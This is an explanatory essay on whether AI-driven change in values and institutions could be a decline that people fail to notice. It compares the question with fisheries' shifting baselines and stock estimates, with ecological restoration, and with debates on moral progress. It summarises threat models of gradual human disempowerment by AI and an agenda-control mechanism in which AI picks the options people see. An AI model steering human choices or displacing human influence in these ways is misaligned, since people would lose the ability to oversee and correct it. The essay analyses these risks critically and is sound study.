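# Whether Social and Value Change under AI Can Count as an Unnoticed Decline

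## What a claim of unnoticed decline under AI says

An unnoticed decline is a change for the worse that the people living through it do not recognize as one. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that whole societies could go through such a decline. In their account, people first hand over their work to AI, later a good part of their decisions, and eventually turn to it for much of their reading and confiding. Each step makes sense at the time, but people end up with little say in how their society runs, without any machine revolt or single disaster to mark the change.

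The argument has a precedent in environmental science, where trained observers failed to notice slow losses of fish. But scientists can estimate how many fish a sea once held, and there is no comparable count for values, norms and institutions. When people change how they bring up children or settle disputes, the change may be progress, loss or neutral drift (neither better nor worse by the standard in use). So anyone who says that a society is declining without noticing has to show much more than that it is changing.

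### The shifting baseline

The precedent comes from fisheries science. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Pauly (1995) described how each fisheries scientist treats the size of a stock at the start of their career as normal and measures later gains and losses against it. When the next generation starts work, there are fewer fish, and the newcomers take the smaller amount as normal. A shifting baseline is a reference point that moves in this way with each generation or career, so that a long fall looks like several small ones.

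Suppose a stock starts at 100 units and loses 30% during each scientist's career. The first scientist sees it fall from 100 to 70, her successor from 70 to 49, and the third from 49 to about 34. Each correctly measures a 30% loss, but none reports the total loss of about 66%, because each makes the mistake of counting from the stock's size at the start of their own career. The same mistake would hide a slow recovery just as well.

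Pauly wrote his one-page essay in a hurry. In *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, an interview by the ocean conservation group Oceana, he recalled that a journal editor had a gap to fill after another contributor failed to deliver. He offered an expert's observation about his own profession and urged fisheries science to use anecdotes about the past. He left it to others to test whether people really forget in this way.

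The idea has already been applied to AI, though to safety practice in laboratories rather than to a whole society's values. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its term from the study of accidents, where it describes how an organisation gets used to breaking its own rules when nothing bad follows. The paper argues that each generation of AI systems that companies release without a catastrophe loosens the unspoken safety baseline for the next, and that stricter standards become harder to argue for just as the systems become more capable. This is close to Pauly's mechanism, with generations of machines in place of generations of scientists. Most people would agree that laxer rules for more powerful systems are a change for the worse, but claims about a whole society's values cannot assume such agreement.

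### The thesis of gradual disempowerment

The fullest statement of the wider claim comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their thesis is that the step-by-step replacement of people by AI could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Human influence here means the degree to which what people want or do makes a difference to what these systems produce. The authors contrast this path with the sudden takeover that discussions of AI risk usually have in view, and it needs no plotting machines. Six claims make up the argument:

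1. Large social systems such as economies and governments shape the human future, and at present they are fairly well aligned with people. Nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways. They act on them explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also hold them in check implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
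3. If AI supplies the labour and the thought, both kinds of hold weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one spreads. Money buys influence over policy, and friendly policy brings in more money.
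6. If several systems go wrong together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and at the extreme unable to keep themselves alive. The authors count that as an existential catastrophe.

Writers on AI safety mostly call an AI system "aligned" when it does what its designers intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to economies and governments, and they mean how far such a system satisfies what humans want. They expressly make no claim about whether present systems are just. The injustice of today's economy therefore does not refute their thesis, since an unjust economy can still respond to what people buy and what work they refuse. Supporters of the thesis also cannot treat the present as a good state from which every departure is a decline.

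The argument depends largely on the implicit kind of alignment. A firm that needs workers has to pay them, and workers who can walk out have some influence over what the firm does. States similarly need citizens to pay taxes and to fight, Kulveit said in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. He compared a future state run mostly by AI with today's oil states, which in his view tend to be authoritarian because they can do without most of their citizens' taxes. The analogy describes a tendency with exceptions, such as Norway, which is a major oil producer and a firm democracy. In culture, people have so far made the songs, stories and arguments and passed them on to each other, so human tastes and needs have constantly shaped culture. AI that composes, writes and keeps lonely people company makes that influence less certain.

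Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in each of the three systems. People are relatively disempowered when their share of influence shrinks, even if they live as well as before or better. They are absolutely disempowered when they can no longer secure what they need. In the economy, people who are relatively disempowered would live comfortably while AI systems steer most production and investment, whereas those who are absolutely disempowered would struggle to get basic goods. People could still enjoy a culture they contribute little to, or that culture could come to harm them. A state could look after citizens who have no real means of directing it, or it could stop looking after them.

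Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and people decide how 90 of them are used. Decades later it produces 1,000 units a year, and people decide how 200 of them are used. They control more than twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%. This is relative but not absolute disempowerment, and anyone who looked only at living standards would report steady improvement.

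### Failing to notice and failing to act

Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Pauly, and failure to notice plays a smaller part in their argument than the comparison with fisheries suggests. They do give several reasons for expecting it. Implicit alignment is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever lived without it. Economic growth can mask the loss of influence, as in the example just given. Some of the harms are hard to recognise in advance. And when a whole civilisation changes at once, there is no unaffected society to compare it with. These are reasons why people might miss the change rather than observations of anyone missing it, which a forecast could hardly provide.

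A shorter version of the paper appeared in July 2025 as a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its lay summary addresses the objection that humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. The answer given is "Not necessarily", but the explanation is nearly all about coordination. If voters try to use the state to protect human jobs, companies that gain by replacing people will spend part of their growing wealth on influencing both the state and public opinion, and they will grow wealthier still if they succeed. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented, and AI may also give it new ways to shape what they think and do. Those who resist the pressure to cut people out lose their positions to those who give in.

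Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to be unaware of it. CBS News illustrates the competitive pressure with an imaginary hammer manufacturer who likes his staff and wants to keep them. A competitor buys robots, customers want the cheapest hammer, and the owner must either replace his staff or go out of business. He knows what he is doing. People throughout a society could likewise read every warning, agree with it, and still lose their influence. That would be gradual disempowerment, but not an unnoticed decline. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks what AI-driven robots can do, told CBS News that the idea is not in the mainstream consciousness, which suggests that people are failing to notice. But he also said that many people feel powerless in the face of the problem, which means that those people are aware of it.

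A separate line of work gives the failure to notice a larger role. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux said that losing human agency to AI "might not even feel like a loss" and could come as a convenience or a relief. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled how groups that include AI systems reach decisions. One way people can lose agency in their work is through what they call agenda control, in which the AI selects the options people see but does not vote. People do not miss an option they never knew about, so the failure to notice is part of how agenda control works, whereas it is absent in the hammer factory. The model shows how this could happen, but finding out whether it is happening in any actual committee, household or ministry requires observation.

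The difference between relative and absolute disempowerment also affects what people could miss. People who cannot get food or heating know it. An unnoticed decline is most plausible where living standards hold up while people's influence shrinks, but that is also where it is hardest to show that the change is for the worse. European aristocrats lost a great deal of relative power as industry grew, yet many went on living comfortably, and few people today would call the change a decline. A defender of the thesis can answer that the aristocrats lost power to other human beings, who have human needs, and that losing it to machines is different. That is a fair answer, but it is a judgement about who ought to hold power, which we cannot draw from records of power alone.

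### Three claims that need separate evidence

"We are declining and nobody has noticed" sounds like one assertion, and it contains three.

**A change happened.** Showing this requires the same measurement at two or more dates, or a credible reconstruction of the earlier state. Impressions of how things used to be are weak evidence, for the reason Pauly gave.

**The change was for the worse.** Measurement alone cannot establish that a change was for the worse. Someone also has to give a standard by which the later state is worse than the earlier one, and defend it to people who do not already share it. Boudreaux himself says that in many ways his agency has grown with AI, because he can now build software and simulations that he couldn't build before. He also worries that he tends to accept whatever a model gives him. Both effects could be real, and deciding which matters more is a value judgement.

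**The people living through it did not notice it.** The evidence for this has to come from what people believed at the time, and it has to be separate from the evidence for the change. A lack of complaint is not enough, because people don't complain if they have lost something without knowing it or if they have looked at the change and liked it. If a writer treats the lack of complaint as a sign of how deep the decline goes, critics will say that nothing could count against the claim, and the writer will need to answer that charge separately.

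Any of the claim's three parts can hold while another fails. A society can change for the worse while its members watch it happen, or change for the better without their noticing. In practice, good evidence for one part can make the others seem better supported than they are. Clear evidence of rapid change makes it easy to feel that something must be going wrong, and a persuasive account of forgetting makes it easy to assume that something valuable was lost.

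### Baseline and standard

A baseline is the state or level with which one compares a later state. A standard is the rule for ranking one state as better or worse than another. The standard determines which state is better, but the baseline year has to be chosen separately.

The baseline and the standard for judging change are easy to confuse in fisheries. The baseline is scientists' estimate of the stock before fishing. The standard, roughly that a sea emptied by overfishing is worse than a full one, is so widely shared that nobody bothers to state it. Once Pauly's scientists have the right baseline, the verdict is almost automatic. With values, correcting a shifted baseline shows how much has changed, but not whether the change is for the worse. A historian could establish exactly how the people of some country thought about marriage, privacy or obedience in 1990, and readers would still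 disagree about whether the years since had brought improvement.

Kulveit and colleagues use the satisfaction of human wants as their standard, and they propose metrics for tracking human influence over time. But what people want can also change. If AI comes to shape culture, and culture shapes what people want, then people in 2060 may be content with arrangements that their grandparents would have hated. The system would then be well aligned by the wants of 2060 but not by those of 2025, and the definition of alignment does not by itself settle whose wants count.

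To compare the tests proposed for claims of unnoticed decline, this report applies each one to the same invented case. In one country, the share of adults who consult an AI assistant before a serious personal decision rises from 5% to 60% in fifteen years.

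## What makes the fish-stock baseline objective, and what values lack

Fisheries scientists can say how far a stock has fallen because they estimate how large it would be without fishing. They call this the unfished biomass, or B0. Biomass is the total weight of the fish, though scientists often count only the mature females because the next generation depends on them. Nobody has ever weighed an unfished stock, and fishing often began long before anyone kept records. Scientists therefore have to use a model to estimate the baseline that would correct the forgetting Pauly described, and people still have to decide what the result means.

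### How scientists estimate an unfished stock

Scientists start from catch records, the ages and lengths of sampled fish, and research surveys that cover the same waters year after year. *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination* (Methot, Karp and colleagues, 2025), written for the managers of US fisheries, explains that none of these measures the breeding stock directly. Scientists therefore build a model population in which fish hatch, grow, breed and die. They subtract the recorded catches and adjust the model until it roughly reproduces the data. Then they calculate how large the stock would be without fishing.

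In its simplest form the calculation multiplies two numbers:

B0 = R0 × S0

R0 is the number of young fish that join an unfished stock in an average year. S0 is the weight of breeding fish the stock supports per young fish joining each year, allowing for those that die early. For example, if 20 million young fish join each year and S0 is 5 kg, the stock has 100 million kg, or 100,000 tonnes, of breeding fish.

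The relationship between the number of parents and the number of young fish is harder to estimate. Analysts describe it with steepness, the share of normal reproduction that a stock maintains when its breeding biomass is down to 20% of the unfished level. A stock with high steepness recovers easily. The data are often insufficient to estimate steepness, because reproduction varies so much from year to year and because fleets had often thinned the stock before anyone recorded the ages of fish. Analysts then use a value from similar species or fix one by assumption. Methot and colleagues counted 35 US stocks with a fixed steepness in early 2024 and 14 with an estimated one, while more than 140 others relied on a substitute measure. They warn that fixing steepness largely determines the reference points before the data have any influence.

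They also distinguish "virgin" from "unfished". A virgin stock is the actual stock before any significant fishing. An unfished stock can be either that or the stock that would, in theory, exist without fishing. So a fisheries baseline may be a claim about the past or about what would have happened without fishing.

### A stock that fell before the records began

A hypothetical fish stock of 100,000 tonnes shrinks to 60,000 before anyone records its size. Three scientists then study it, one after another.

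| Period | Start (tonnes) | End (tonnes) | Fall in the period | Share of unfished stock left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before records | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40%, unmeasured | 60% |
| First career | 60,000 | 40,000 | 33% | 40% |
| Second career | 40,000 | 24,000 | 40% | 24% |
| Third career | 24,000 | 15,000 | 37.5% | 15% |

Each scientist reports a fall of between 33% and 40%, but the total fall is 85%. If the third scientist read her predecessors' notes, she would still find only a fall from 60,000 to 15,000 tonnes, which is 75%. The earlier loss is in no record, so someone has to reconstruct it.

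The reconstructed baseline can determine whether a fishery stays open. Suppose managers close a fishery when the stock drops below 20% of its unfished size, and the current stock is 15,000 tonnes. If they estimate the unfished size at 60,000 tonnes, the stock is at 25% and fishing continues. If they estimate it at 100,000 tonnes, the stock is at 15% and fishing should already have stopped.

Methot and colleagues describe a useful check for such cases. The analyst works out how depleted the stock must already have been when records began for the verdict to change, then asks whether that is plausible. In the example, the stock of 15,000 tonnes is below the 20% limit if its unfished size was more than 75,000 tonnes, which would mean that fishing had removed more than a fifth of it before the first record. Old harbour accounts or a fisherman's diary might show whether this had happened even if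 they could never yield a figure for B0, which is a good reason to take Pauly's advice about anecdotes seriously.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, tested such estimates against later ones. For example, an assessment published in 2010 estimates the stock in that year, and later assessments re-estimate the 2010 stock using more years of data. The team gathered 986 assessments of 230 stocks and compared 756 older estimates with the latest assessment's estimate for the same stock and year. Because most fisheries lack a modelled B0, the team expressed each stock as a share of its largest size in the modelled record. For the 38 stocks with both figures, the two were close, with the historical maximum on average 5.8% higher than B0.

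The older assessments overstated how much of the stock remained for 152 of the 230 stocks (66%). On average, they were 11.5% too high, and 17% of them were more than 1.5 times the later estimate. The overstatement was largest for depleted stocks. With 14 years of hindsight, the estimates for collapsed stocks had halved, while those for undepleted stocks had risen by 23%.

For overfished stocks, the error was greatest in the final year of each assessment, the year managers use to set catches. Stocks that were flat therefore seemed to be growing. Edgar and colleagues call these phantom recoveries, and they kept reappearing at later dates in new assessments. Assuming the same bias persists for another ten years, the team estimated that 24 of the stocks have collapsed below a tenth of their historical maximum, while current assessments show 13. The 11 extra stocks are the source of the paper's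 headline figure of "85% more" collapsed stocks.

Most of the error was in the estimates of the current stock, which the older assessments overstated by 9.8% on average. Their estimates of the historical maximum hardly differed from the later ones. The maximum could still be too low, as the idea of shifting baselines would suggest, because the modelled records covered 47 years on average and fleets may have thinned the stock before the records began. In the invented example, the recorded maximum would be 60,000 tonnes.

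Other fisheries scientists disputed the study. Steven Cadrin called its findings "invalid" in a news report that Saving Seafood (2024) excerpted, partly because the latest assessments may be just as wrong as the older ones. Chance errors in the latest assessments would produce some of the pattern that Edgar and colleagues found. If the latest estimate for a stock is too low, the stock is more likely to land in the depleted group, and its earlier estimates will look too high even if they were right. The reverse happens with healthy stocks. But Edgar and colleagues got much the same result when they sorted the stocks by their condition five years earlier, and chance errors would not easily explain the overstatement across all 230 stocks. In the same news report, Ray Hilborn said that many managers already correct for such bias and that about half of the world's stocks have no assessment.

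Pauly himself took the other side in *Taking stock of global fisheries* (2024), written with Rainer Froese. They accept the finding and mainly blame models that overestimate how productive a depleted stock is. Such models can have more than 40 parameters, and analysts set several of them to values that worked in the past, which may bias the results towards what the analysts expect. Froese and Pauly would return to simpler models, but the comparison they cite to support this comes from a study that Froese led.

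The dispute is serious, but everyone in it agrees on what they are trying to estimate and can name evidence that would help. Edgar and colleagues recommend surveys that do not depend on fishing boats, and counts inside marine reserves where fishing is banned. These reserves show roughly what an unfished stock looks like today.

### A baseline that moves with the climate

The sea changes even without fishing, so some scientists calculate a dynamic B0, which is the biomass the stock would have in a given year if nobody had ever fished it. They rerun the fitted model without the catches but keep the natural good and bad years. Methot and colleagues point out that this assumes fishing has not altered the biology of the stock, which may not be true.

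Suppose warming has made the invented sea less productive, so that the stock would now be 50,000 tonnes without fishing. The 15,000 tonnes that remain are 15% of the original stock but 30% of the dynamic baseline. If the fishery had to close below 20%, it would close under the first measure and stay open under the second. Both percentages can be correct, because the first compares today's stock with the original stock and the second compares it with what the stock would be today without fishing.

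Managers who adjust a baseline to follow the climate can end up adopting a shifting baseline on purpose. If they read several poor years as a lasting change in the sea and lower the reference points, the stock looks healthier and they cut fishing by less than they otherwise would. Methot and colleagues therefore recommend presuming that fishing caused a decline until someone shows otherwise. As evidence against that presumption, they would want consistent signs of environmental change, similar effects in several stocks, a stock that hardly responds to changes in fishing, and good reason to think the old conditions will not return.

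That caution seems right for the US West Coast, where *Changes in the productivity of US West Coast fish stocks* (2023) found that models with changing productivity fitted better for only seven of 31 stocks. But a fixed baseline can also mislead. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compared fishing rules for three stocks whose productivity had changed and found that adaptive rules could protect the fish better in lean periods and allow larger catches in good ones.

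### Who sets the targets

Even if managers knew B0 exactly, they would still have to decide how many fish to leave in the water. Australian harvest strategies aim for 48% of unfished biomass and set a limit at 20%, according to the country's Fisheries Research and Development Corporation (FRDC). The target for some groundfish on the US Pacific coast is 40%, and a stock counts as overfished below 25%. Canadian limits usually lie between 20% and 30%, and a minister decides whether to close the fishery, as the Ocean Frontier Institute's *Climate change is transforming our oceans* explains. The stock in the example, with 24% left at the end of the second career, would be overfished under the Pacific rule but still above the Australian limit.

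These percentages depend on both biology and the purposes of the people who set them. US law bases its fishing rules on the maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch a stock can support over the long term. By that standard, a stock at 40% of its unfished size may be at the right size, and hardly any manager wants to restore every stock to 100%. Someone who cares more about seabirds and seals than about catches might choose a higher target.

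### The dispute over which past to restore

People who restore damaged landscapes face a harder version of the problem, because they have to choose a past state to aim for. Prior and Smith (2019) examined two restoration projects in *The normativity of ecological restoration reference models*. At Carrifran, a valley in southern Scotland, volunteers have been replanting the woodland of 6,000 years ago, using pollen from a peat bog to work out which trees grew there. They chose that date because the woods were then near their richest in species and farming had not yet begun.

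The evidence did not settle every question. The peat also held a few pollen grains of small-leaved lime, a tree that one adviser doubted had ever been native so far north. He still thought it might be worth planting, and it might do well in a warmer Scotland. Another member of the group objected that this would compromise the goal of an original wildwood, and the group took lime off the list.

At Walden Pond in Massachusetts, the chosen past is much more recent. A 1922 deed calls for preserving "the Walden of Emerson and Thoreau", and restorers later chose shoreline plants from Henry David Thoreau's mid-nineteenth-century notes. But the land around Walden was largely deforested in his day. People now remember the railway through the woods as part of the landscape because Thoreau wrote about it, while they regard the modern roads as intrusions. Prior and Smith see little difference in the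 ecological damage the railway and roads have done.

Prior and Smith conclude that the restorers first decided what counted as damage and then looked for a past that suited their judgement. They call the resulting models "normative visions" but caution against assuming that every restoration project works this way. At Carrifran, people could disagree even about whether the landscape had changed for the worse. Sheep have grazed those hills since at least the thirteenth century, and many people find the bare slopes beautiful.

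Other ecologists doubt that any past state should serve as the target. When Kotiaho and colleagues proposed in 2016 to measure damage against a "pre-degradation" state, a reply titled *Restoration* called this an unrealistic "Garden of Eden" baseline, because species are always migrating, evolving and dying out. *Ecological restoration in the light of ecological history* (2009) takes a middle position. Because people have greatly altered many ecosystems and the climate has kept changing, it recommends restoring historical ecosystems where they can survive and preparing to guide new ones elsewhere. Accepting such "novel ecosystems" has angered some conservationists, and Ensia's *Novel ecosystems are a Trojan horse for conservation* (2015) dismisses the idea as a bandwagon. Alagona, Sandlos and Wiersma (2012) consider baselines a poor way to set targets but historical knowledge essential, provided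 that people check how early observers got their numbers.

The two sides can agree on which trees grew in a valley 6,000 years ago and still disagree about whether to plant them, so more pollen evidence would not settle their dispute.

### What values, norms and institutions lack

The fish case has three advantages: there is one quantity to measure, there was a state before fishing pressure began, and nearly everyone agrees that a collapse is bad. Values, norms and institutions have each of these advantages to a different degree.

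Some social changes are easier to measure than fish stocks. In the invented country, researchers can survey people about whether they consult an AI assistant before a serious decision. Institutions also record things such as how many citizens voted or how many appeals a human official decided. Norms are harder to measure because they consist largely of what people expect from one another, but researchers can ask about those expectations too.

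Cod can be totalled in tonnes, but a society's values cannot be combined into a single figure, because no unit lets us subtract a loss of loyalty from a gain in tolerance. The meaning of a measurement can also change over time. Boats with better gear catch more fish per day even while the stock shrinks, so a survey vessel uses the same net each time. Pollsters can repeat the same question, but they cannot stop people from changing what they mean by "consult" or "a serious decision".

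No human society exists without human influence, so values have no equivalent of a virgin stock. But if the pressure is AI, there was a time before it, and the starting figure of 5% in the invented case comes from close to that time. This is a real baseline, but a weaker one than B0. A fish stock left alone would usually grow back towards its unfished level, and scientists can watch that happen in a marine reserve. A country that gave up its AI assistants would not return to the habits of fifteen years earlier, because many other things would have changed in the meantime. The equivalent of a dynamic B0 would be an estimate of how the country would have developed without AI, which is far harder to produce than a model run without catches.

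The records may also begin too late. Suppose, to invent another number, that 45% of adults were already searching the web before serious decisions when the survey started. Someone worried about AI assistants would measure the rise from 5%. But if the worry is that people rely on machines in general, much of the change had happened before the first survey, just as the fish stock had already lost 40,000 tonnes. The right baseline therefore depends on which change someone is worried about.

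Agreement about which direction is worse varies most from case to case. Fishers, cooks and conservationists want different things from the sea, but they all lose when a stock collapses, and they argue mostly about how many fish to leave in the water. Some social changes command similar agreement. Hardly anyone regrets that people stopped defending slavery, and few would be indifferent if judges began taking bribes. But people disagree sharply about whether the decline of churchgoing or of obedience to parents is a loss, and a change in how strangers greet each other may be neither good nor bad.

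Values also differ from fish stocks in that the standard for judging them can change as they do, as happens when AI shapes what people want. A young woman who learns how her grandparents thought about marriage may know the baseline well, but she judges it by values she acquired during the change. Values and fish stocks differ in degree on measurement, and they differ most in the standard used to judge them.

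In the invented country, someone who thinks good decisions depend on good information may call the rise from 5% to 60% progress, while someone who thinks adults should learn to make up their own minds may call it a loss. Both can accept every figure in the survey, and a more accurate survey would not reduce their disagreement.

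## Telling progress, neutral drift and loss apart

People also disagree about a change because they compare it with different things. Someone who says AI has made a society worse may mean worse than it used to be, worse than it would have been without AI, or worse than any society ought to be. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

### Three possible baselines

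Loneliness is a useful example because hardly anyone disputes that it is better to have fewer lonely people. The figures here are invented. Before AI companions and assistants spread, 20% of adults in a country say they are often lonely, and ten years later 24% do. Researchers estimate that without AI the figure would have reached 27%, because more people now live alone. The health ministry considers 15% the most a decent society should tolerate.

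| Baseline | Level | Today's 24% by comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past | 20% | 4 points higher | Loneliness has got worse |
| The same years without AI | 27% | 3 points lower | AI has helped |
| A fixed threshold | 15% | 9 points higher | Too many people are lonely |

All three verdicts are correct. Other causes raised loneliness by seven points and AI lowered it by three, for a net rise of four. If ministers compared loneliness only with its past level and banned the companions, they might push it up towards 27%. If an AI company quoted only the three-point reduction, it would be right about its product but would leave out that nearly a quarter of adults are still lonely. The country was already above the threshold before AI arrived, so being above it doesn't show that AI is to blame.

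The past is usually the easiest baseline to measure, and a world without AI is the hardest. If researchers estimated that the figure without AI would be between 22% and 30%, AI might have added two points or prevented six. They could compare towns that adopted the technology at different dates, but only while some towns still lack it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that claims about disempowerment are hard to pin down partly because they involve such counterfactuals. A fixed threshold requires no historical data, but someone has to defend the choice of 15%.

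A writer who claims that AI caused a decline needs two baselines: the past, to show that things have become worse, and an estimate of the world without AI, to show that AI is to blame.

### The problem of the judge

When values change, every possible judge holds the values of some particular time. Suppose we could place a society's values on a line from 10 to 50, where no position is better than another. The values move ten points every fifty years, and each judge thinks a society is worse the further its values are from their own.

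| | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the society's values | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Distance from a judge of 1900 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Distance from a judge of 2000 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Distance from a judge of 2100 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Although neither 1900 nor 2100 is better than the other, the judge of 1900 sees two centuries of decline between them, and the judge of 2100 sees two centuries of progress. The judge of 2000 sees progress up to her own day and decline afterwards.

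In his full interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Duvenaud calls the appearance of steady moral progress "a moral optical illusion". He argues that the past looks steadily worse the further back we go because we are measuring its distance from our present values. We should therefore expect the apparent progress to reverse after today, with future values looking stranger and more wrong to us the further they move from ours. He was answering the common argument that it would be a mistake to let us fix our values for good now, because it would have been a mistake to let people do so a thousand years ago.

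People would look back with approval after real moral progress, but they would also do so after aimless change, so their approval is not evidence of which one happened. This does not show that past progress was unreal. The disapproval of older people is no better as evidence. Sauer notes in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that Assyrians were already complaining about the young 4,000 years ago, and people have kept complaining through good changes and bad ones. Some of this disapproval may be attachment to the familiar, which the reversal test is meant to detect.

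A person's verdict on a social change is stronger evidence when it goes against their upbringing. If young people who have never known anything else come to regret the change, or old people who fought it admit that it did good, we cannot explain their view simply by when they were born.

Wiblin objected that Duvenaud's argument depends on moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If such facts exist, ethics may resemble natural science, where freezing beliefs in the year 1000 would have preserved many errors. Duvenaud agreed, but said this made no difference to what we should do, because AI successors would by default care about growth rather than true morality. That may be a good reason not to hand the future to machines, but it doesn't help us judge a change in values among people who are still in charge.

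The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches the same problem in an essay from his series on otherness and control in the age of AI. Almost anyone is glad that nobody arranged for them to have different values. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad of this, he points out, so the gratitude of our descendants is a poor test. Carlsmith suggests asking whether the earlier people would approve of the change if they understood it and thought it through. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could have explained to him why it was wrong, he might have come to welcome its abolition by his own values. The weakness of this test is that we have to guess what Aristotle would have said, and modern readers are likely to guess that he would have agreed with them.

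### Hanson's argument that values have always drifted

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who worry about AI are treating an old process as a new one. His 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, starts from three long trends: humanity's power has grown, that growth has sped up, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. Since lifespans haven't shortened, people now see more change in a lifetime. The old therefore share the world with young people who are more powerful and want different things. Hanson argues that it matters little whether their successors are humans or machines.

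Hanson later gave a reason for counting machines as successors. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he writes that human behaviour now descends mostly through culture rather than DNA. He regards AI systems as our descendants because we are giving them our own tendencies towards laughter, friendship, law and democracy, which they will pass on to the systems they help to build. The usual reply is that AI would change values much faster than human generations do. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson answers that human culture also changes quickly, and that he does not see why calendar time should matter rather than the number of events that those involved live through.

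Hanson's history is hard to dispute, but it shows only that drift is normal. The AI researcher Katja Grace told him it would be bad if the future went to value systems that produced nothing she thought good. According to Lantz's paraphrase in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, he replied that values had always changed a great deal and would continue to. That is a reason to think such a future would not be unusual, but it does not address Grace's claim that it would be bad.

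Hanson himself also regards drift as harmful. In *Our Big Oops*, he describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones and then an elite monoculture, while health, wealth and peace made it rare for cultures to die out. He thinks that with so little variety and selection, norms drift away from what helps a society survive, and he counts falling birth rates among the results. He therefore judges change by whether it is adaptive. Someone who values women's freedom to have fewer children could accept all his facts and call part of the same change progress.

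In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson suggests that AI could restore the missing selection. Digital minds could multiply faster than their economy grew, so their wages would fall to bare subsistence, and poverty and war could again destroy badly adapted cultures. He would accept changes in their values as large as those human values would have undergone without them. This uses the world without AI as a baseline, and Carlsmith's essay shows why that baseline is not enough by itself. If human values would have drifted without AI to something we would find horrifying even after full reflection, it is no comfort that AI would take us equally far. Anyone who cares how the future turns out would then have reason to try to steer both kinds of change.

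The most important reply to Hanson comes from Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture, though they do not answer him directly. Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. Many spread because they helped those people, as recipes and ways of settling disputes did. Harmful ones could spread too, but a culture that ruined its people tended to disappear along with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, believed in neither violence nor sex. This limit on harmful cultures was loose enough to permit slavery and genocide. But if AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and act on them, even this limit could disappear, and an ideology could flourish while the people around it did badly.

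Hanson and Kulveit's group agree that selection used to keep culture roughly in check, but they disagree about what AI would do to culture. The group's reply seems to me stronger than Hanson's case. Harsh selection among digital minds would favour cultures that help digital minds survive, and those cultures need not be good for people. Describing AI as an acceleration of an old process leaves out that digital minds would carry culture instead of people. However, the reply depends on culture becoming able to do without people, and AI assistants that firms must sell to human customers still depend on them.

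Kulveit and colleagues admit that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. They note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. But they argue that we can still study how a culture affects human welfare. This works well for hunger, pain and early death, which are bad for people in any century, but less well for a life of comfortable dependence, because the generations disagree partly about whether such a life goes well. And if welfare means getting what one wants, it also depends on the culture, since culture shapes what people want.

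They also write that human culture might flourish as never before and still become marginal. They say this has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences but whose peoples have little influence in modern states. They call such an outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to correct the culture if it later became harmful.

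### Ways to recognise moral progress

Philosophers have looked for ways to identify moral progress without simply trusting the latest generation's judgement. Philip Kitcher understands it as progress from a problem rather than towards a goal. Doctors who learn to treat an infection have made progress even if nobody can describe perfect health. Similarly, a society can make progress by reducing a recognised harm without knowing what an ideal society would be like. Earlier and later generations then need to agree only that the harm was real and that it has shrunk.

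Such verdicts apply only to particular functions. In a passage that Sauer quotes, Kitcher says that we can judge progress fairly easily when we ask how well a society performs one function, but that overall assessments are difficult because they involve many functions. A society may have got better at caring for the sick and worse at keeping old people company. Kitcher's approach can support both findings, but it provides no way to weigh one against the other, which we would need in order to claim that society as a whole is in decline.

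In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell emphasise inclusion. On their account, a society improves when it recognises the moral standing of those it used to leave out, for example by abolishing slavery. Sauer agrees that this is progress but considers it one type among many, and often a by-product of other gains. AI also makes inclusion harder to use as a test of progress. Duvenaud imagines a future in which a family's acre of land looks "criminally decadent" because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings. If those beings can suffer and enjoy things, someone who measures progress by inclusion might welcome the new attitude, even though the family would have lost its home and its say.

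Buchanan and Powell also require that people's moral abilities play a part in causing the change. If a natural change in the environment wiped out many infectious diseases, they would call the result a great improvement but not moral progress. They even hesitate to call the long fall in violence moral progress, because it seems to have come largely from institutions that gave people incentives to behave peacefully. Sauer finds this too narrow. He considers it a clear case of moral progress when institutions reliably make people behave better, whatever their motives. If AI software kept people from cheating and quarrelling while their own judgement weakened, Sauer could count the better behaviour as moral progress and Buchanan and Powell would not, though all three could still regret the weaker judgement.

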